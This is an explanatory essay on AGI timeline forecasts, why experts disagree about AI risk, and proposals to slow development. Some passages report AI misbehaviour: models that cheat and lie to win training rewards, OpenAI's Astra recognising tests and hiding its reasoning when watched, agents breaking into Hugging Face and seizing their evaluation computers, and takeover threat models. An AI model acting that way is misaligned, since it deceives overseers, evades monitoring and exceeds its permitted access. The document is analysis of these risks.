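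For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. University researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. This could be because company researchers have inside knowledge, or because people who expect explosive growth are more likely to work at these companies. Separating the two explanations would require interviewing the same people before and after they joined a company.

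Selection also affects the people who study AI's dangers. In February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety, who had attended or were about to attend a summit on existential security, answered a survey about AGI. Their median date for its arrival was 2033. People who expected AGI in 2080 would have had less reason to make AI safety their career. To a reader who gets most of her information from AI companies and their most worried critics, the agreement on the date seems like stronger evidence than it is, because the two groups disagree about almost everything else.

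### Todd's scorecard

In October 2026 Todd compared 18 months of predictions with what had happened. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were the main group to have overestimated it, and only slightly. He advised assuming that what they predict will happen in six months will take between six and 18 months.

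Several of his examples come from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which he joined in August 2025:

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025; 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard programming problems | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
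| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP or employment by now | Most forecasters: none | None |

On the first two questions Todd expected more than most of the panel did, so most of the panel's forecasts were even less accurate than his. He gives two reasons for his mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread gains from low scores. He treated a rise from 2% to 4% as equivalent to a rise from 10% to 12%, but on many tests it represents about as much progress as a later rise from 10% to 20%.

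Todd scored his own forecasts along with everybody else's. In March 2025 he had published an article arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and critics accused him of believing the companies' hype. When he now admits that he was too cautious, he is also saying that his critics were wrong. He reports his failures frankly, including the 7% chance he gave AI of solving a major open problem in mathematics by the end of 2027. But some of the forecasts he scored were informal remarks in an article, so he had some freedom in judging how they had turned out.

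Todd's examples also aren't independent tests, because better models raise scores in mathematics, programming and METR's tasks at the same time, and increase revenue as well. If progress had slowed in 2025, the same forecasters might have overestimated it on nearly every question. Todd's scorecard is good evidence that they underestimated one surge in progress, but it doesn't show that they will underestimate progress over the next few years.

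Forecasters did not underestimate progress on every test. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* discusses one on which they had expected higher scores than any model achieved. Epoch AI didn't think forecasters should change their views much because of this result. Between them, the models had solved 87% of the problems, and the best single model may just have been unlucky.

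Todd's advice about leaders is hard to apply to AGI. If what they predict for six months' time takes up to 18 months, their predictions could be coming true up to a year late or taking up to three times as long as they said. These are the same for a six-month prediction, but not for a longer one. Hassabis's two to three years would become at most four if the delay never exceeds a year, but up to nine if it grows in proportion to the forecast. Todd's 18 months of data aren't enough to tell which is right, so a reader who trusts his scorecard could expect AGI by 2030 or not until the mid-2030s.

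Accurate predictions of test scores also don't guarantee accurate predictions of AGI. Epoch AI found that people who expected AI to do every task before 2030 tended to predict higher scores, but it noted that someone could expect rapid gains on tests and still have a long timeline. For example, by spring 2026 the superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks two years sooner than the experts did, yet their median for AGI was 2047. They evidently think that most of the difficulty comes after AI can do a day's programming. Todd's scorecard provides no evidence on whether they are right.

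### How many independent opinions?

When ten well-informed people give similar dates, it's tempting to count this as ten pieces of evidence. That would be right if their mistakes were independent, because they would tend to cancel out. If the mistakes are correlated, n people are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent opinions, where ρ is the correlation between any two people's errors. If ρ is 0.5, ten forecasters are worth 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand forecasters are worth only 2. Even if ρ is just 0.2, all 2,778 researchers in the 2023 survey are worth about five.

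Nobody can measure ρ for AGI forecasts until AGI arrives, but the forecasters clearly rely on shared evidence. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, a post on LessWrong, charts how well-known forecasters revised their dates. In 2025, only Todd moved his date earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their date moved it earlier. They may have been responding reasonably to the same news, but if that news was misleading, it misled them all in the same direction. A large share of the published short timelines now rely on the METR graph and METR's study of Anthropic.

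That post also notes that a perfectly rational forecaster should never be able to predict which way she will revise her own forecast. If she knew that next year's evidence would make her expect AGI sooner, she should already expect it sooner. AI Impacts' date for machines that can do every task has moved earlier in every survey since 2016, which suggests that the researchers surveyed keep adjusting too little. A reader could allow for this by choosing a date somewhat before 2042. A much larger adjustment would be risky, because dates can also move later, as the forecasters' did in 2025.

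Agreement between forecasts is stronger evidence when they use different methods. Sarma and colleagues think the shift towards earlier dates is more credible because it appears in surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. But the people behind all three saw ChatGPT's release, so their forecasts may have shifted partly for the same reason.

How much an opinion should count depends on why the person holds it. If a forecaster expects AGI in 2028 because METR's time horizons keep doubling, someone who has already studied METR's data learns little more from her date. She may be a better judge of the data, but she has no additional data. An engineer who has used an unreleased model does have additional evidence, though nobody outside the company can check what he says about it. Opinions like his are more informative but easier to fake, which is why METR's access to Anthropic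 mattered so much, even after the redactions.

Disagreement among informed people is evidence too. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander keeps some probability on dates after 2045, partly because smart people think such dates possible, such as the "AI as Normal Technology" team, who expect AI to change the world slowly. Suppose someone's own reading of the evidence gives a 70% chance of AGI within five years, and an equally well-informed friend says 10%. Unless she has reason to think that one of them has seen or understood more than the other, she should end up near 40%, which is no longer a short timeline.

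## Why the same timeline alarms some people and not others

Someone who has settled on a date for AGI still has to decide whether to dread it. That depends on what she thinks will happen once AGI exists. Three forecasters with invented numbers show how much this matters:

| | Chance of AGI by 2029 | Chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives by then | Resulting risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60% | 5% | 3% |
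| Ben | 60% | 70% | 42% |
| Chloe | 10% | 70% | 7% |

The last column is the product of the other two. Ana and Ben expect AGI equally soon, but Ben's risk estimate is 14 times Ana's. Chloe thinks AGI by 2029 is unlikely, yet her risk estimate is more than twice Ana's.

The table covers only AGI that arrives by 2029. If Ben and Chloe are both sure that AGI will come eventually, and think it will be just as dangerous whenever it comes, each puts the total risk at 70%, though Chloe expects AGI later.

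The date AGI arrives affects the total risk of catastrophe if people can use the time before then to make it safer. Suppose Ben and Chloe agree that the chance of catastrophe is 70% if AGI arrives in 2029 and halves with each further decade of preparation, to 35% in 2039 and 17.5% in 2049. If Ben thinks the chances of AGI arriving in those three years are 60%, 30% and 10%, his total risk is 42% + 10.5% + 1.75%, or about 54%. If Chloe thinks they are 10%, 30% and 60%, hers is 28%. Ben's estimate is nearly twice Chloe's only because he expects AGI sooner.

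Extra time might help less than this, because companies could use it to build bigger data centres, so that the next breakthrough would run on far more hardware, or less careful developers could catch up. Anyone who expects AI to cure diseases would also see harm in delay, because about 60 million people die every year.

Ana and Ben could disagree about how hard alignment is, how fast AI will improve after AGI, whether people can correct its mistakes in time, or whether companies and governments can agree to hold back.

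### The optimists' condition

Amodei set out the hopeful case in his essay "Machines of Loving Grace" in October 2024. He imagined "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", which he thought could exist as early as 2026. It would consist of millions of copies of a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He didn't expect it to transform the world immediately, because experiments and clinical trials take time however clever the scientists are. But he guessed that it could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, which might defeat most diseases and double the human lifespan.

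Altman's "The Gentle Singularity", from June 2025, is more about how the change will feel. He wrote that the takeoff had already started and that people would get used to each new marvel, just as they had got used to chatbots. He expected AI to produce new insights in 2026 and robots to do useful physical tasks in 2027.

Amodei and Altman both make alignment a condition of the good outcome. Amodei deliberately left the risks aside to describe what people stand to gain by avoiding them. Altman's plan is to solve the alignment problem first, and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. A doomer can therefore accept most of both essays. She would reply that nobody has met the condition, and that she fears millions of very fast geniuses with the wrong aims. Progress that feels gentle to the public could also be abrupt inside a company that hasn't released its best model.

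People who work on the same models at the same company can disagree about how likely the condition is to be met. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests its safety methods, said in September 2026 that the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was more than 10%, according to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*, a Romanian news report. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, called 10% a reasonable estimate. The same report says that Marcus expects AI to worsen cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation but sees no credible way for it to wipe out humanity soon.

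An aligned AI could still be dangerous, because it would do what its owner wanted. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that if a handful of companies each ran a million copies of their smartest few AIs, about ten minds would decide almost everything. Nobody can choose those minds' values yet, but anyone who learns how will have enormous power. Stephen Casper, who is about to join Harvard as a professor of public policy, worries more about this than about rogue AI. He told Shapira, in *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE*, that he wants to pause AI and halt research on aligning superintelligence with its creators' goals.

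### Does the doomers' argument need a near date?

Yudkowsky and Soares's book argues roughly as follows:

1. Developers don't write an AI's goals. They grow the AI by adjusting billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well.
2. Good behaviour in training doesn't guarantee the aims the developers wanted. Evolution gave people a taste for sugar because sugar supplied energy, and people used their intelligence to invent sweeteners without any.
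3. A superintelligence with strange aims would have uses for the resources that keep people alive, and a reason to stop them from interfering.
4. It would win a conflict with humanity.
5. Engineers usually learn from failures, but nobody would survive this one to try again.

None of these steps includes a date, but Yudkowsky and Soares limit their thesis to AI built with anything like present methods and understanding. A later date would leave more time to find better methods, so someone who expected safety research to succeed by 2060 could accept the whole argument and worry much less about superintelligence arriving in 2090. Yudkowsky and Soares think companies are far from the understanding they need, and want governments to stop the race for superintelligence.

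The case for that demand also depends on when superintelligence would arrive. Banning the most powerful AI for three years would be a small sacrifice if superintelligence were otherwise due in 2029, but a ban that began sixty years too early would be a much larger one. They answer that nobody can tell how close superintelligence is, and that acting too late would be fatal.

*Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, 2025) objects that the book treats ignorance about AI models as evidence of danger. Developers can't fully explain how their models work, but that doesn't show that the models have aims of their own. This is a fair criticism of step 2, which needs evidence about what training produces. The paper also objects that no existing system could improve itself, but this objection became weaker after METR's study of Anthropic.

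Amodei replied to this kind of argument in "The Adolescence of Technology", an essay from January 2026. He thinks it assumes that an AI will single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal, whereas real models pick up many humanlike motives and personalities from their training text. He still considers loss of control a serious risk, but not an inevitable result of building powerful AI.

Christiano, who is less certain of disaster than Yudkowsky, has more recent evidence for step 2. In his 2026 lectures, he argued that current training produces models that seek high scores, and that they increasingly cheat and lie to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He told Patel that no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence. His organisation is working on a theoretical alternative, and he puts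 its chance of success nearer 10% than 50%, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*.

### Mistakes and the speed of progress

Alignment doesn't have to work the first time if people can find the mistakes and fix them. Whether they can do this depends largely on how fast AI improves after it reaches human level.

Suppose a company needs six months to find and fix a hidden fault in a model. If it builds a new generation every year, it can fix the fault before the faulty model has done much to build its successor, but if it builds one every two months, three more generations will have come from the faulty model by then. Rodriguez makes the same point about Anthropic, where a faster research loop leaves less time to check each model before it helps build the next.

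People may also lose the ability to recognise models' mistakes. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, told Reed (2026), a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that superintelligence could arrive within two to three years. People can usually judge and correct a model's work while it is at or below human level. Beyond that level, models will increasingly provide the feedback that trains their successors. Irving shares many doomers' timeline but does not predict the same outcome. He thinks companies' alignment plans might still work after this change, but he has seen no compelling evidence that they will.

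Some safety checks are already becoming less reliable. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra model could tell about half the time that researchers were testing it. When they told the model that someone was reading its reasoning, it wrote down much less of that reasoning. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

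An optimist could answer that small accidents usually come before big ones, and that people learn from them. In July 2026, for example, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI contained them, published a report and paused some of its training. Christiano thinks the agents followed nearly the same course as an attempted takeover, since they gained control of the computers that ran their own evaluation. He thinks they mainly lacked the ambition to go further and the idea that people were obstacles.

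The incident supports both sides. People caught it and the harm was small, but nobody had intended it. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) suggests that many people doubt the next step in the argument, which is that a similar incident with a much stronger model could grow until nobody could reverse it. He believes it could, but he also lists better endings. For instance, the AI might collect its reward and seek nothing more, or people might notice while undoing the damage was still practical.

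### Slow effects

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to have plenty of time to notice problems. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), they compare AI with electricity, which took decades to change factories because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. They expect hospitals and banks to adopt AI only as fast as these institutions can change their procedures, however fast companies improve their models.

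They conclude from this that AI is less dangerous, as well as slower to bring benefits. An AI has to prove reliable at minor tasks before an organisation gives it authority over important ones. If it tends to grab power or ignore instructions, this will probably show up early, and the organisation will have a commercial reason to fix it. They also distinguish an AI's capability from the power people give it, and think ordinary methods such as audits and computer security can limit that power.

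Narayanan debated these claims with Kokotajlo on Bankless' *AI DEBATE* (2025). According to the Limitless Podcast's summary, Narayanan holds that AI is powerful but controllable, and slow to reshape society. The weak point in his argument is that slow adoption by hospitals doesn't slow down an AI company, which can use a new model for its own research the day it finishes training. Kokotajlo's and Christiano's scenarios both begin with AI companies using models this way. Narayanan's argument is stronger against someone who expects AI to take over by gradually running the economy.

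In November 2025 the two camps published a statement of what they agreed on. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until strong AGI arrived, but that strong AGI in the near future would not be normal. They also agreed that alignment was unsolved and that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad. Their disagreement about danger therefore depends a lot on when they expect strong AGI, which is much more capable than a system that passes most definitions of AGI.

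### Do earlier dates go with more worry?

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, to argue with one another for eight weeks. Both groups barely changed their forecasts. The median worried participant ended with a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic with 0.12%.

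Yet both groups gave about a 90% chance that very powerful AI would exist by 2100, so the gap didn't come from doubts that it was possible this century. They also mostly agreed about what would happen by 2030. The participants looked for questions that would be settled by then and change their minds. The best one was whether evaluators would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, but it accounted for only a small part of the gap.

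The sceptics mostly expected the world to change slowly enough for people to adjust. When the institute asked about a wider range of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the sceptics put the chance at 30% and the worried group put it at 40%. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how soon things could go wrong after powerful AI arrived. The study had 22 participants, so it can't show how common these views are, but it is unusually good evidence of why people hold them.

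Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts also found that some saw AI as a tool people can control, while others saw it as an agent people might not be able to control. Although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to gain resources and avoid being switched off. The least worried experts tended to be the least familiar with AI safety ideas like this one. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to look them up.

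AI Impacts' surveys provide a rough test of whether earlier dates make researchers more worried. Between 2022 and 2023, the date researchers gave for machines that can do every task moved 13 years earlier, but their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, stayed at 5%. That suggests a weak link at most, though people tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so a small rise in worry might not show.

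Responses also varied widely around the median. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane note that between 37.8% and 51.4% of the 2023 respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Even so, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Many researchers who were optimistic on balance also saw a substantial risk of disaster.

The public seems even less sensitive to the date. In an experiment published as "Future Shock or Future Shrug?", the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told randomly chosen groups of Americans that transformative AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. The date made little difference to their support for job retraining or a basic income. The experiment was about work, not extinction, and a few sentences from a researcher may be less persuasive than a year of news. But the result casts doubt on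 whether announcing a nearer date alone would make the public demand action.

### Christiano's change of advice

Some specialists have reacted strongly to earlier dates. In a 2023 interview with Patel, Christiano put the chance at 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040, which the podcast called relatively modest timelines. He was already working to prevent an AI takeover, and that year he put its overall probability at 22%. He then wanted companies to adopt policies that tied stronger safety measures to more capable models, but now he wants them to pause.

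He explained why in the Hinton Lectures, which he gave in Toronto from 9 to 11 November 2026. They covered why AIs might try to take over, why they might succeed, and what people should do. He sees a high risk of a takeover within three years, by which he means AI systems making the decisions that humans make now. Anyone trying to stop them would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the US military. He expects that many people would die, but he would consider the loss of self-government a disaster even if nobody died.

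Christiano told his audience that this risk can't be calculated from a model or a comparable past event, so 10%, 50% and 90% would all be subjective opinions. In his interview with Patel, he gave a rough one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. If half of such cases ended in a takeover, the risk from the coming year would be about 17%. That is fairly consistent with his statement, quoted by thezvi, that the risk would be "significantly more than" 10% if developers went ahead at full speed.

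He also said much of the risk is more than a year away. Mother Jones describes the prediction of a takeover within months as an outlier even among specialists in these dangers, most of whom think the worst risks are more likely a few years off.

Lifland's warning that humanity might lose control within 3 to 12 months appeared in general news reports such as the Swedish outlet Omni's *Ny AI-rapport väcker skräck*. Readers may have understood it very differently. An OpenAI employee quoted by thezvi complained that some people use "no longer in control" as a euphemism for extinction, while others mean that human decisions gradually matter less. Two forecasters who gave the same probability of losing control could therefore mean outcomes that differ by billions of deaths.

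### Who would slow down first?

In September 2026 Amodei called on the leading companies to slow down together. His essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", asked for outside evaluators inside each company, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Musk's SpaceXAI supported the call, according to The Indian Express, while Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia and President Trump opposed it. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter on the same theme, as Shapira (2026) notes in *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?*

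A company that slows down alone may lose customers, investors and researchers to its rivals, so each can want a slower race and still refuse to slow down first. Rodriguez points out that since 2025, OpenAI's safety rules have allowed it to weaken its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk system that lacks them. The problem is worse when companies believe AGI is near, because a company that expects to win in two years has more to lose from a six-month pause than one that expects the race to last for twenty.

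Companies also need a way to tell whether the others are keeping to an agreed pace. According to thezvi, OpenAI has published figures on how well its models predict text after their initial training, and proposed them as a measure of progress that other companies could publish too. This common measure would help, but it would leave out any gains from later training.

Christiano's plan depends on security. He wants companies to pause improvements to their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. He argues that if China stole a superintelligence halfway through an intelligence explosion, the American companies could no longer risk slowing down, even if they saw their own models going wrong.

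Others hope to bring China into an agreement. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published a detailed proposal centered on a joint system with China for regulating AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes the proposal as a story that runs to 2040, in which America makes only good choices and every other country behaves as it naturally would.

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, whose company Gladstone AI advises the US government on AI risk, doubt that a treaty is possible. Jeremie Harris told Shapira, in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, that the Senate would have to ratify it and that nobody yet has the technology to verify that China had stopped. The brothers expect Trump and Xi to order a pause only after an AI accident kills a great many people. Someone who agrees with them will find a short timeline much more frightening than will someone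 who thinks governments can act on a warning.

### Kokotajlo and Erdil

Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed more about what to do than about the odds of an intelligence explosion before 2029 when Patel brought them together on 27 November 2026. Kokotajlo puts the odds above 50%, and Erdil puts them at about 20%.

Erdil's views had changed considerably. In 2025 he and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu told Patel that AGI was three decades away. According to the description of the episode, *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, they also found an intelligence explosion implausible and thought "alignment" was the wrong way to frame the problem. But they expected explosive growth, with the economy doubling every year or two. Erdil and Matthew Barnett had also discussed on an Epoch AI podcast how to get beyond stories of utopia or doom by thinking about many AIs and people adapting to one another.

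Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion at 20% and still thinks the world needs a workable plan, which makes sense because a precaution can be worth taking against an unlikely danger. Suppose better security at AI companies is justified if the chance is above 5%, and a complete halt to AI development only if it is above 40%. Both men should then support better security, but only Kokotajlo should support a halt. They agreed on one measure that requires little sacrifice, which was that America should stop antagonising China if it may soon need China to sign a treaty.

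Patel thought another important disagreement was about how AIs will treat people once AIs are far smarter and more numerous than we are. Today's AIs mostly seem nice. Someone who expects this to last can be calm about AGI arriving soon, but someone who thinks the niceness is a habit from training that will give way under pressure has reason to worry whenever it arrives.

Kokotajlo and Erdil ended with predictions that anyone can check within about a year. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil expects that by then AIs will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online game shop, and guide robots through simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at about human speed.

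### Planning for more than one date

Mowshowitz argues in thezvi that a plan is bad if it needs more time than superintelligence in 2027 would allow, or if it fails when nothing dramatic happens that year. Evidence for either outcome could prove misleading. For example, a few days after METR reported that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, OpenAI found only a small increase on a similar measure of its own models, according to Mother Jones.

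People's AGI timelines affect how they spend their time. A student who starts a doctorate in AI safety in 2026 will finish too late to help with superintelligence in 2027, but she could be very useful in 2035. An engineer who improves a company's security this winter could help in both cases. Suppose a funder gives a 40% chance to AGI by 2029 and 60% to later dates. One project would cut the risk by ten percentage points only if AGI came by 2029, and another would cut it by ten points only if AGI came later. On her estimates, the first project cuts the total risk by four points and the second by six. She may find AGI by 2029 frighteningly likely and still have good reason to fund the project that helps only if AGI comes later.

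People who expect AGI very soon argue that preparations for an early date are more urgent, since anyone preparing for 2040 can start next year. This is a good argument for doing the urgent things first, but a weaker one for abandoning slow work altogether, because a school or research field that closes in 2027 can't easily reopen in 2030. Also, if campaigners tell the public that everything will be decided in 2027 and it isn't, fewer people may listen to them in 2030.

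### Does talk of AGI crowd out present harms?

Some critics think that the argument about dates is a distraction. When an open letter in March 2023 called for a six-month pause, the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues replied that it ignored harms that AI systems were already causing, such as the exploitation of workers and the spread of synthetic media. They have a point if public attention is limited, because politicians who spend time on superintelligence have less time for those harms.

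Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025. Headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's survival made participants who saw them more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate problems such as bias and misinformation. On average, participants were more concerned about the immediate problems to begin with.

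The experiments measured people's worries shortly after they read a headline. They can't show how a parliament divides its time or a charity its budget, where money for one cause often comes out of another. The causes also overlap more than the critics imply. Casper has little fear of extinction from rogue AI, but he wants taxes and regulation to restrain the leading companies because he thinks their power could enfeeble the public. An independent audit could reveal both a model that discriminates against job applicants and one that cheats on its safety tests.
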